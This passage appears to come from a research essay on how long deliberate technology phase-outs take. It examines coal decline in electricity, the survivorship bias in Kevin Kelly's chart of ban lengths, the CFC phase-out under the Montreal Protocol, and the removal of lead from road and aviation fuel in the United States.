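Grübler describes a failure more directly related to safety. Sparks from wood-burning steam locomotives set fire to American towns and forests, and during the nineteenth century inventors patented more than a thousand devices to stop them. None solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. The data include that replacement, with a takeover time of 12 years, but not the failed search for a safer steam locomotive, because a substitute that never takes over has no takeover time. So even a good estimate from these samples applies only to how long a switch will take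 if it succeeds.

Research on deliberate phase-outs is recent and has produced few figures for how long they take. Rinscheid et al. (2021) define phase-outs as interventions meant to end the use of something harmful, and list their timing and interaction with innovation as a subject for further work. Bento, Nuñez-Jimenez and Kittner write in *Decline processes in technological innovation systems* that most studies cover one industry in one country and are hard to compare. Their comparison of incandescent bulbs, oil heating, nuclear power and combustion-engine cars examines what drives decline, such as loss of legitimacy and withdrawal of resources, rather than how long it takes. In November 2025, Newell, Trencher and colleagues still described understanding of such policies as limited in *Decline by design*.

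The best measurements of speed cover fossil fuels in electricity generation. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) searched the records of 105 countries and the main world regions from 1960 to 2018 for ten-year periods in which the use of coal, oil or gas fell. Counting recent pledges to give up coal, they found 147 falls of more than 5% of total electricity supply.

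Falls were much slower in larger electricity systems. Of the 11 falls of more than 30%, 10 were in countries that generated less than 50 terawatt-hours a year, about half as much as Norway or the Netherlands. In systems of 100 to 1,000 terawatt-hours, almost all falls were slower than 25% a decade, though British coal fell by 30% between 2007 and 2017. In systems above 1,000 terawatt-hours, falls of more than 10% were rare. A country that gets half its electricity from one fuel needs 20 years to stop using it at 25% a decade, and 50 years at 10% a decade.

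Speed also depended on the substitute. Many of the faster declines in large systems replaced one fossil fuel with another, often in much the same power stations, so the new fuel was close to a drop-in substitute. Others replaced oil or coal with nuclear power when governments feared for their fuel supplies. Growing demand for electricity made a fast decline harder, because new plants had to meet the extra demand as well as replace the old fuel. Vinichenko and colleagues also found that declines over 20 years were usually no faster than those over ten, and often slower, because use of the fuel grew before or after many of the ten-year declines. A fast decline over ten years is therefore weak evidence that a phase-out will finish.

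Vinichenko and colleagues found that governments' pledges to phase out coal fall within the range of past declines in countries of similar size. The phase-outs can take longer than pledged. Ontario's government promised in 2003 to close its coal plants by 2007, but the last one closed in 2014, eleven years after the promise. The province already had mature substitutes, including hydroelectric and nuclear power, and according to Sovacool it spent more than $21 billion on cleaner sources and another $11 billion on the grid. I know of no comparable sample in which the substitute was clearly worse when the restriction began.

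### Have bans grown shorter?

In *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that bans on technology never last and are getting shorter. He looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years and found about 40. Among the early ones, Japan outlawed guns for a century and Ming China banned ocean-going ships for three centuries. Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that the later bans were shorter. He attributes this to technologies now becoming obsolete sooner, so that bans on them do too.

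But the chart includes only bans that had ended. In 2006, a ban that began in 1700 could appear with any length up to 306 years, while one that began in 1990 could appear only if it had lasted 16 years or less. The chart would slope downwards even if nothing had changed. Suppose that bans have always had a 2% chance of ending in any given year, so that they last 50 years on average. The ones that had ended by 2006 would then look like this:

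| Year the ban began | Average length, in years |
|---|---|
| 1700 | 49 |
| 1900 | 36 |
| 1950 | 23 |
| 1990 | 8 |

Kelly may still be right that bans have grown shorter, but we can't tell from his chart whether the trend is real or created by the selection. A fair test would include bans still in force, such as the one on biological weapons, and treat their length so far as a minimum. It is also less certain than it sounds that technologies now come and go faster. Grübler found that the average rate of change in the United States had tended to rise since 1800, but he suggested that this could be because more technologies are in use, without any one of them spreading faster than before.

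The length of a ban is a poor measure of whether it worked. Kelly calls prohibitions postponements, and he allows that a better replacement might turn up during the delay. His chart would put two 15-year bans at the same point even if one succeeded, ending because nobody wanted the old technology any more, and the other failed, ending because users never found anything as good.

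## Ozone-depleting chemicals and the order of ban and substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as refrigerants. They were cheap, and unlike the gases they replaced, they didn't burn or poison people. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow plastic foam, cool cars and clean electronic circuits. But CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. When governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use, nobody was yet selling an adequate substitute for the hardest applications. This is only one case, but it is a forced switch that began before the substitute was ready, and the samples of coal phase-outs include no such switch.

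### From the first warning to the phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1975 the consumer-products company Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in them. Regulators banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978. American CFC consumption fell by half, according to Smith (1998), a study of the ethics of CFC strategy at DuPont, the largest producer.

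DuPont and several rivals had begun to look for substitutes for the other uses. In October 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze CFC production, but the incoming Reagan administration did not pursue it, and newer estimates of the expected ozone loss were lower. The producers thought substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) recounts that, with no rule expected, they ended their research programmes around 1981.

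EPA took the issue up again after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued it in 1984. A 1977 law required the agency to regulate any substance it judged likely to endanger health by affecting the stratosphere. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, credit the lawsuit with bringing the United States back into international talks. In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became famous as the ozone hole.

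In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It took effect in January 1989 and required industrialised countries to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that few observers had thought strong international controls possible.

In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within ten days DuPont called for a total phase-out, reversing the position its chairman had taken three weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to the start of 1996.

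### How fast consumption fell

Dugoua calculates from UN data that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. In Fisher and Pry's sample, the median takeover of one technology by another lasted 26 years. But countries moved at very different times, as IndexMundi's figures for Hungary (*Consumption of all Ozone-Depleting Substances in ODP metric tons*) and Brazil show. These figures are in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.

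| Year | CFC consumption, Hungary | CFC consumption, Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,390 | 8,539 |
| 1992 | 1,675 | 8,934 |
| 1994 | 844 | 10,778 |
| 1996 | 0 | 10,872 |
| 1999 | 1 | 11,612 |
| 2002 | 0 | 3,001 |

Hungary followed the schedule for industrialised countries and stopped using CFCs in 1996, although its industry was also shrinking in those years. Brazil, as a developing country, had a ten-year grace period. Its consumption peaked in 1999, the year the first limit on developing countries took effect, and then fell by about three-quarters in three years. Substitutes had been on sale in richer countries for most of the 1990s without reducing Brazil's use of CFCs. Brazil could switch quickly after the limit because other countries had already developed the substitutes.

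### Easy uses and hard ones

Spray cans were the easiest use to change. American companies switched to hydrocarbon propellants, or to pumps and roll-ons. European companies kept using CFCs at home, even though the sprays they sold in the United States no longer contained any. In 1987 cosmetic and similar sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

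After the Montreal Protocol, European spray makers first hoped that the chemical industry would supply a drop-in substitute, but within two years they had turned to hydrocarbons. These required more investment in factories but cost less than the chemical industry's alternative (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Hydrocarbons had therefore been a good substitute for about a decade without displacing CFCs in Europe.

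Some cuts in CFC use needed no new chemical. CFCs were so cheap that garages let the leftover gas escape when they refilled a car's air conditioner. In 1988 carmakers, the EPA and environmental groups developed equipment to recover and reuse the gas. Within a year, companies had sold more than $2 billion of this equipment.

Cleaning electronic circuits looked much harder. The solvent, CFC-113, had no obvious chemical replacement, and the American military required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. One promising candidate from DuPont proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, the company told the Los Angeles Times (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). Electronics companies instead switched to water-based cleaning or to a solvent made from natural products, or changed their soldering so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700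 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

Refrigeration and air conditioning took longest. A refrigerant has to evaporate and condense at the right temperatures inside a machine designed around it, without corroding the parts, catching fire or poisoning anyone. Falkner reports that the sector's use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990 before falling. Manufacturers waited for the chemical industry to supply close relatives of CFCs, either HCFCs, which contain less chlorine, or HFCs, which contain none. Both later proved flawed. HFC-134a was the leading candidate for refrigerators and cars. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, but nobody had fully tested their toxicity, made most of them cheaply at scale or adapted equipment to them.

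The difficulty also depended on how much manufacturers were willing to redesign. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. Germany's main manufacturers opposed the idea at first, but by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules kept these models out of the United States.

Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the phase-out in various roles, estimate that only about 15% of former uses of ozone-depleting substances switched to other fluorine-based chemicals. Different technologies, better containment and doing without accounted for the rest. The chemical industry's search for close relatives of CFCs was therefore a poor guide to how long most users would need. The 1987 target of a 50% cut was also less demanding than it looks, because removing CFCs from sprays could achieve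 most of it and recycling much of the remainder. Eliminating the other half required new refrigerants.

### What the industry forecast

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, described DuPont's forecasts in a statement to Grist. In 1979 the company reported that several molecules might replace CFCs, but that each would need ten years of research and cost at least twice as much. When the EPA asked for an update in mid-1986, DuPont gave the same answer because it had done no further research.

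That September, DuPont said publicly that with the right incentives, producers could introduce alternatives in volume within roughly five years. They would need that time for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment. This was about half the ten-year forecast from a few months earlier in 1986, which rests on Parson's account.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
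| 1979 | Ten years of research | Research stopped around 1981; no new refrigerant was ready in 1986 |
| Mid-1986 | Still ten years | Industrialised countries ended CFC production after nine and a half years |
| September 1986 | About five years to supply alternatives in volume | DuPont scheduled commercial HFC-134a for the end of 1990, after just over four years |
| 1988 | No commercial HFC-134a before 1993 | The same schedule was at least two years faster |

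The forecast of "ten years of research" was about right for the whole phase-out but too long for the first commercial product. By 1993, DuPont was making alternatives at eight plants, including the world's largest for HFC-134a. There was no progress in the seven years after 1979 because nobody was funding the research. The ten years begin only when the research does, so a government that waits for a substitute before imposing a ban may find that the substitute is still ten years away.

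Forecasts of what substitutes for CFCs would cost rose as engineers learned more. In 1987, experts working for the EPA estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. DuPont expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFCs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Even at ten times the price, a kilogram of refrigerant would cost $13 to $18, a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Few buyers noticed the difference, so the substitutes could replace CFCs without first becoming as cheap.

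Many American industries stopped using CFCs faster, at lower cost or with greater environmental benefits than they had expected, according to the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States*. Protecting the ozone layer was still expensive. In *An industry perspective*, Vogelsberg estimated the total cost at several tens of billions of dollars, much of it yet to be spent.

### Whether the substitutes came first

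When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody had proved an alternative to CFCs in any major use. Parson therefore calls it simply wrong to conclude, as many people have, that governments could ban CFCs because substitutes were already available. Producers knew of plausible molecules and had found possible ways to make them, but there was still no proven alternative in March 1988, when DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business. The important advances came over the next few years, each for a particular chemical in a particular application. American producers had endorsed something like a freeze on emissions, and they protested loudly when the negotiators moved to a 50% cut.

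Parson traces the rival story, that DuPont had a secret breakthrough, to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives of the British producer ICI. The description fits an article by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. In a later account, Maxwell and Briscoe mention the breakthrough only as something European producers suspected.

In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke draws on work with Betsill to argue that, since the 1970s, partial substitutes had made each new rule politically easier, and the prospect of rules had encouraged work on better substitutes. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol. American regulators started with the uses that already had substitutes and left the difficult ones for later, so the first steps cost little.

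The two sides agree on most of the facts. Parson accepts that DuPont's 1986 comments about alternatives helped the negotiations a little, and Pielke accepts that the threat of regulation motivated research. They differ mainly on what counts as a substitute. A patented process for making HFC-134a showed that a new refrigerant might be possible, but refrigerator makers could not buy the chemical, and nobody knew whether it was safe. In August 1988 the industry still had nothing that matched CFCs for efficiency or durability, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

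For refrigeration, the evidence favours Parson. Pielke is right that the substitute for sprays came before the 1978 ban, and that uses where CFCs were easy to replace gave negotiators a cut they could promise. The full phase-out agreed in June 1990 partly supports each view, because DuPont was still months from producing HFC-134a commercially, but the main producers had already said they would give up CFCs.

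### Dugoua's test

In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Dugoua used patents and scientific articles to measure how much research the treaty caused. The study covers 14 molecules, including 12 that producers had selected for environmental study by 1988 and two that historians name as candidates. Dugoua searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for each molecule's various names and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned them.

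Both counts were low and fairly flat before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards. But chemical research in general might also have been growing, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. The study uses hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have many industrial uses and no connection with ozone. From a list of 171, Dugoua chose the 28 whose earlier trends most resembled those of the CFC substitutes, after excluding any that appeared far more often. The estimated effect is a difference between two differences:

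effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (pollutants after 1987 − pollutants before).

The calculation also adjusts for the documents' subjects. It gives about 21 extra patents per molecule per year from 1988 to 1992, a rise of almost 400% from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, the rise through 1995 is more than 500%.

These figures treat the molecules as independent, although 40% of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate that counts each document once and treats all 14 molecules as a single unit. This estimate compares the unit with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. The estimated rise is about 135% for patents, or 84 extra a year, and 180% for articles.

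The second estimate is safer because counting a patent several times inflates the number of extra patents. It also inflates the percentage if inventors began to list more of the molecules together after 1987, which seems likely once all of them were candidates for the same job. Even by the lower estimate, research on the substitutes more than doubled.

The increase in patents becomes statistically clear in 1989, two years after the treaty, and the increase in articles in 1990. Dugoua dates each patent by its application, so some of the delay is the time it takes to produce something worth patenting. Articles also had to pass review, which takes about nine months on average in chemistry and engineering.

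Monthly counts of patent applications on the substitutes climbed gradually after the September 1987 treaty, which is evidence against the story that DuPont or a rival had finished a substitute before 1987 and kept it quiet because there was no market. The treaty would have created that market, and several companies were working on the same molecules, so any company that delayed risked losing the patent to a competitor. Hidden inventions should therefore have produced a burst of applications within months of the treaty. The gradual trend is similar for companies with and without earlier patents on the substitutes. Of the 566 companies that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had not done so before.

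This is good evidence against a large stock of hidden inventions, but weaker evidence against a single important invention, which might need only a few patents. In the weeks after the treaty, DuPont and Allied, the second-largest American producer, applied for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of both companies' patents date from after 1989.

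Patent counts also don't show whether a substitute was safe, how much it cost or when anyone began to use it, so they cannot give a parity time or a takeover time. They leave out solutions other than the 14 molecules, such as hydrocarbon sprays and circuit boards that need no cleaning, which accounted for much of the replacement. Some patents that mention the molecules have other purposes, and the most cited ones are about drug delivery.

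The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of what followed. Dugoua's estimates include the effects of national laws and of the 1990 and 1992 agreements. The scientific findings of March 1988 and DuPont's decision to leave the business also came before the rise in patents. Public alarm alone is an unlikely explanation, because patents also rose for nearly all the molecules that had only industrial uses. But the study cannot show how much research a 50% cut would have produced if governments had never tightened it.

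### How a modest rule forced new technology

The American aerosol ban of 1978 had no visible effect on patents for the 14 molecules. Companies already had other ways to make a spray, so the ban changed what they sold without giving them a reason to invent anything. To force new technology, a rule has to cover uses that lack a substitute, and companies have to believe it will last.

The Montreal Protocol did both, although producers could easily meet much of its first target. It convinced them that CFCs would become scarcer everywhere. One earlier study had estimated that holding production at 1980 levels would raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. A 135% rise in patents is an ordinary response to a change of that size, similar to the long-run sensitivity that David Popp found for energy prices. It is also the shift in research that Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts.

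Research then made stricter rules affordable, and governments that could not agree on a total ban in 1987 agreed on one in 1990. Dugoua argues that this sequence corrects an influential theory that countries sign only those environmental treaties that would have cost them little anyway. The theory assumes that the cost of cutting pollution is fixed. If each cut leads companies to develop cheaper methods, a modest but binding first treaty can make a stricter one affordable.

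Falkner objects that a focus on technology-forcing rules makes companies look too passive. The same treaty applied to sprays, electronics and refrigeration, but these industries moved at very different speeds. Electronics companies had weak ties to the chemical industry and were used to redesigning their processes, while refrigerator makers relied on their chemical suppliers. Companies also influenced the rules, because governments could not easily judge whether a change was feasible until someone had made it. The objection is sound, but it concerns how quickly each industry moved and which substitute it chose. Parson's chronology and Dugoua's patent data still indicate that the search for substitutes became serious only when a binding rule seemed likely.

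### Why the producers went along

Few companies made CFCs. Smith reports that in 1985 DuPont had half of the American market and 27% of the world market. The company could afford to stop making them, since they brought in only about 2% of its sales and little profit. The basic patents had expired in the 1940s, and the aerosol ban had left American producers with more factories than they needed.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that these conditions gave DuPont a commercial reason to support international limits. The substitutes would be specialised products with high prices, and DuPont would have few competitors because making them would take advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars. But customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create the market. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, later wrote that the substitutes "could never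 hope to compete" while cheaper CFCs remained available.

DuPont said it based its decisions on the science, and the timing also fits that explanation. One of its scientists sat on the panel that reported in March 1988, and the company changed its position within days. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had settled on its direction in 1986, when it endorsed a cap on emissions, and that the panel's report only sped up the change.

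The company's behaviour does not suggest that it had a finished product waiting. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when EPA wanted ten, whereas a company with a secret breakthrough would have had more to gain from a quick ban. According to Smith, its research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average until 1988. By Falkner's figures, it then spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

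DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies stopped buying its solvents, Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs, and demand for the main CFCs fell faster than the company had planned for.

Cooperation shortened some of the slowest steps. Thirteen producers pooled their toxicity and environmental tests so that each would not have to repeat them. Carmakers jointly promised to adopt HFC-134a before regulators had approved it or anyone was producing it commercially. Andersen and colleagues say this promise gave chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty would have required it.

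Trade rules protected companies that complied. After the American aerosol ban, European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont therefore wanted any new limits to be international. The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. It also raised the prospect of extending the restrictions to products made with CFCs, such as electronics. Because of these rules, a country that stayed out could not expect to take over its competitors' business.

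Developing countries needed a different reason to join. Industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, but use was growing quickly elsewhere, and poorer countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of switching in developing countries with low consumption per person. Multinational companies also took some of the new methods abroad. In Thailand, multinationals making goods for export accounted for 80% to 90% of the use of ozone-depleting solvents, and they pledged to stop using them there within a year of stopping at home.

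## Leaded petrol on the road and in the air

CFCs had so many uses in so many countries that it is hard to say which differences between them mattered most. Leaded petrol allows a closer comparison because the United States has tried to remove the same additive from two fuels. It began moving cars to unleaded petrol in 1974 and banned leaded petrol for them in 1996. Most American piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and the government aims to end its use by 2030.

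### What the lead was for

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. More compression gives more power but also heats the mixture, and part of it may explode before the flame arrives. This explosion, called detonation or knock, can destroy an engine. Octane measures how well a fuel resists knock. American refiners began adding tetraethyl lead in the 1920s because it raised octane cheaply.

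Without lead, refiners had to get octane elsewhere. According to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003), about 40% came from isomerization, which rearranges the molecules of light petrol components. Additives such as MTBE supplied about a third, and other refinery processes supplied most of the rest.

The performance gap was small, except in some older cars that needed a little lead to keep their exhaust valves from wearing into their seats. Unleaded petrol sold for about seven cents a gallon more than leaded, but the EPA put the real difference in cost at about two cents. The agency expected its strictest limit to cost $608 million in 1986, mostly for extra refining. It expected motorists to save $200 million on fuel and about $900 million on maintenance, because lead corrodes engines and exhausts.

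### New cars first, then refineries

| Date | American rule for road fuel |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Larger filling stations must offer unleaded petrol, which new cars with catalytic converters will need |
| October 1979 | Large refineries may use an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon of all petrol (0.8 in the first year) |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol; refineries may trade credits |
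| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams |
| January 1988 | Credits end, and each refinery must meet the limit itself |
| January 1996 | Ban |

Leaded petrol contained about 3 grams of lead per gallon in 1970. Lead ruins catalytic converters, and the first rule aimed to protect them rather than people's health. It let carmakers design new cars for unleaded petrol, while owners of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol. The filler necks of the new cars accepted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps.

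By the early 1980s the amount of lead in petrol had fallen by about 80%. Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refineries caused about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing their cars. Without the limits, new cars would have taken until about 1987 to bring about the reduction reached by 1981.

The EPA calculated in 1985 that a complete ban in 1988 would be worth its cost, but it waited to protect older engines. By the time the ban took effect in 1996, almost every car had a catalytic converter, so the ban removed very little lead. Last use came about 21 years after the 1974 rule, or 16 years after the first limit on refineries. Other countries took longer. Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme.

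### Trading lead credits

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. Small refineries said they could not comply in time, but several large ones had already bought the equipment and did not want their competitors excused. New evidence that lead harmed children then made the limits hard to relax. Tradable credits offered a solution because a small refinery could pay a larger one to remove more lead.

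Suppose a refinery made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter when the limit was 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. It could use 110 million grams of lead. If it used only 80 million, it could sell the right to use the other 30 million. These rights usually sold for under a cent a gram, so the sale would usually bring in less than $300,000.

In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save unused credits until the end of 1987. They saved credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the EPA had forecast. Lead use therefore fell earlier than the limits required, and refineries that needed more time after January 1986 could use those credits. The EPA had expected saved credits to cut the cost of the 0.1-gram limit by 16% to 20%.

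Hundreds of fuel blenders, mainly large service stations, found that they could earn tradable credits by mixing alcohol into leaded petrol, which lowered its average lead content. Their error-filled reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system, and some companies may have sold invalid credits before anyone noticed.

*Leading the Charge*, a political history of the programme, argues that the savings mattered more for making agreement possible than for their own sake. Credits allowed the EPA to cut the lead limit by more than 90% in just over three years without waiting for the slowest refineries or exempting them.

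### Which refineries switched, and when

Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, followed 378 American refineries from 1971 to 1995. During that time 63 of them installed isomerization, which refiners used almost entirely to replace lead. The study estimates the chance that a refinery without the process would install it in a given year:

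h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX).

Here h₀ is a baseline rate, X stands for conditions such as the refinery's size and the strictness of the rules, and β measures the effect of each condition.

The study measures strictness on a logarithmic scale because each halving of the lead content lowers octane by roughly the same amount. Cutting lead from 3 grams to 1.1 is a step of ln(3/1.1), or about 1.0, and cutting it from 1.1 grams to 0.1 is a step of ln(11), or about 2.4. The second cut therefore lowered octane more than twice as much as the first, although it removed only about half as much lead.

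Tightening the lead limit by a tenth of the way from unregulated to virtually lead-free petrol raised the rate at which refineries adopted the substitute technology by about 40%. Larger refineries switched sooner. Refineries that already had a related process, catalytic reforming, were about six times more likely to switch. Refineries with many others nearby, or with sister plants in the same company, switched later, probably because they could buy high-octane ingredients from those plants.

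When refineries could trade credits, those with low costs were much more likely to install the process than those with high costs. The difference was smaller when each refinery had to meet the limit alone. Trading made the switch cheaper, but the study did not test whether it led more refineries to install the process overall. Newell and Rogers point out that a uniform limit could have produced more installations by forcing every refinery to act.

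Kerr and Newell found no sign that refineries were waiting to learn from one another, so a lack of information probably did not cause much delay. The link with strictness is less certain than the 40% figure makes it look, because strictness rose over most of the period and other changes in the industry could account for part of the effect. The measure of strictness also counts the spread of cars that run on unleaded petrol, so it does not isolate the effect of the limits on refineries.

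### Aircraft in 2026

Small aircraft need powerful, light engines, and many get their power from high compression. Detonation that would strand a driver could force a pilot to land in a field. The standard fuel is 100LL, short for "100-octane low lead". About 175,000 active aircraft burn roughly 180 million gallons of it a year, according to the *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, released on July 30, 2026.

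Three companies or partnerships have developed unleaded fuels meant for high-compression engines. This was their position when the plan came out:

| Fuel | Approval for aircraft | Industry standard |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL (GAMI) | Nearly all piston aeroplanes, since 2022; not yet helicopters | None; GAMI uses its own specification |
| 100R (Swift Fuels) | More than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 aircraft | Full standard since September 2025 |
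| UL100E (LyondellBasell and VP Racing) | None yet | Standard for test fuel only |

An owner who wants to use G100UL or 100R must currently buy an approval for the aircraft from the fuel's developer. The FAA can remove the need for that purchase by issuing a fleet authorization, which covers all eligible aircraft. It should do so for 100R and UL100E in 2027, according to *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, a summary of the plan by AOPA, the main American association of pilots and aircraft owners.

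The FAA aims to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, and by the end of 2032 in Alaska, where many communities depend on small aircraft and fuel usually arrives once a year. The agency's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive (Ryan 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). Ben Visser, a former Shell fuels expert, recalls that work on a standard for unleaded aviation fuel began more than 25 years ago and suggests aiming for 2040 or later (Visser 2026, *Can General Aviation Transition to Unleaded Avgas by 2030?*).

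Some kind of unleaded fuel is sold at 212 airports, compared with about 3,200 that sell 100LL. Most of the 212 probably sell fuels with too little octane for high-compression engines. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that 172 airports sold car petrol in early 2025 and 36 sold UL94, a 94-octane fuel. Only four airports sold G100UL in the summer of 2026.

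In October European regulators accepted the American approvals of 100R for more aircraft and engines (Ryan 2026, *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*). But the same month, an investigation found that one San Diego airport had sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years, more than any other airport in the country, even though it also offered an unleaded fuel (Walsh 2026, *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*).

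### Why a drop-in fuel would be faster

The FAA has concluded that a drop-in replacement for 100LL is "not feasible", partly by definition, because the official specification for 100LL includes lead. Its testing programme also found no unleaded fuel that could meet the rest of the specification and suit every engine. An earlier industry project had evaluated 279 experimental fuels.

Every aircraft will therefore need at least a new label by the fuel cap, an addition to its handbook and an entry in its logbook. Some may need different ignition timing, new pistons or even a new engine.

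A drop-in fuel would require nothing of aircraft owners, so the only remaining problem would be supply. The FAA estimates that producers may need more than two years to begin production, and that the supply system outside Alaska holds 9 to 18 months' worth of 100LL. Even if replacing that stock began only after production started, the change could take about three and a half years.

If an airport has one tank and 100 aircraft, and owners have altered only 60 of them to use a new fuel, switching the tank to that fuel leaves the other 40 without fuel they can use. Those 40 owners have a reason to wait until the airport announces its choice, especially as none of the three developers supports mixing its fuel with the others'. An owner who prepares for one fuel may find another on sale at the next airport. A drop-in fuel would require no alterations, so owners and airports would not have to wait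 for each other.

If a tenth of the active fleet, or 17,500 aircraft, needs engine work and workshops can handle 5,000 a year, the work would take three and a half years. The FAA wants at least a year of market experience before the national switch, which would begin in mid-to-late 2028. If the work began then, the last aircraft would be ready around 2032, more than a year after the target. Nobody yet knows how many aircraft need such work, and the FAA's tests are meant to help find out.

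### Approved, but hardly on sale

The unleaded fuel G100UL has been approved for nearly all piston aeroplanes since 2022. The environmental law group Earthjustice and its allies object in *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) that the government still permits leaded fuel even though approved alternatives exist.

But approval is only one part of qualification, because airports, fuel distributors and engine makers also want a standard that the industry has reviewed. Owners and manufacturers have reported damaged paint, swollen seals and deteriorating tank sealant with G100UL, although investigators have not determined the causes. If an engine fails, it may be unclear whether the fuel producer, the airport or the engine maker has to pay. The FAA notes that most fuel sellers' insurance covers only the cost of the fuel, and warns that unresolved liability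 could delay the transition.

In June 2025 a California judge rejected an attempt to make sellers offer unleaded aviation fuel. According to EAGLE, a joint government and industry programme to end the use of leaded aviation fuel, the judge cited the lack of industry consensus and of a specification from ASTM, the main standards body. A fuel could therefore have the regulator's approval for almost every aeroplane and still not be considered ready.

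Federal law also protects the supply of leaded fuel. Under a 2024 act, airports that sold it in 2022 must keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until they offer an unleaded replacement. The FAA must have authorised the replacement for nearly all piston aircraft, and the replacement must meet an industry standard or another standard the FAA accepts. When the FAA released its plan, G100UL lacked the industry standard and 100R lacked sufficiently broad approval. The requirement protects pilots who cannot safely use anything else, but it makes it hard for an airport with one tank to add a new fuel. In 1974, by contrast, the government required filling stations to add unleaded petrol.

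### What differs between the two cases

| | Road | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in use | Cars last 10 to 12 years | Aircraft often last for decades |
| Qualification | Carmakers designed new models for unleaded petrol | Each fuel needs approval for engines already in use |
| Market | Roughly 100 billion gallons a year in the 1980s | About 180 million gallons a year |
| Liability | Carmakers specified the fuel for their new cars | Unsettled among fuel, engine and airport companies |
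| Binding date | 1974 for filling stations, 1979 for refineries | No federal ban yet; California bans sales from 2031 |

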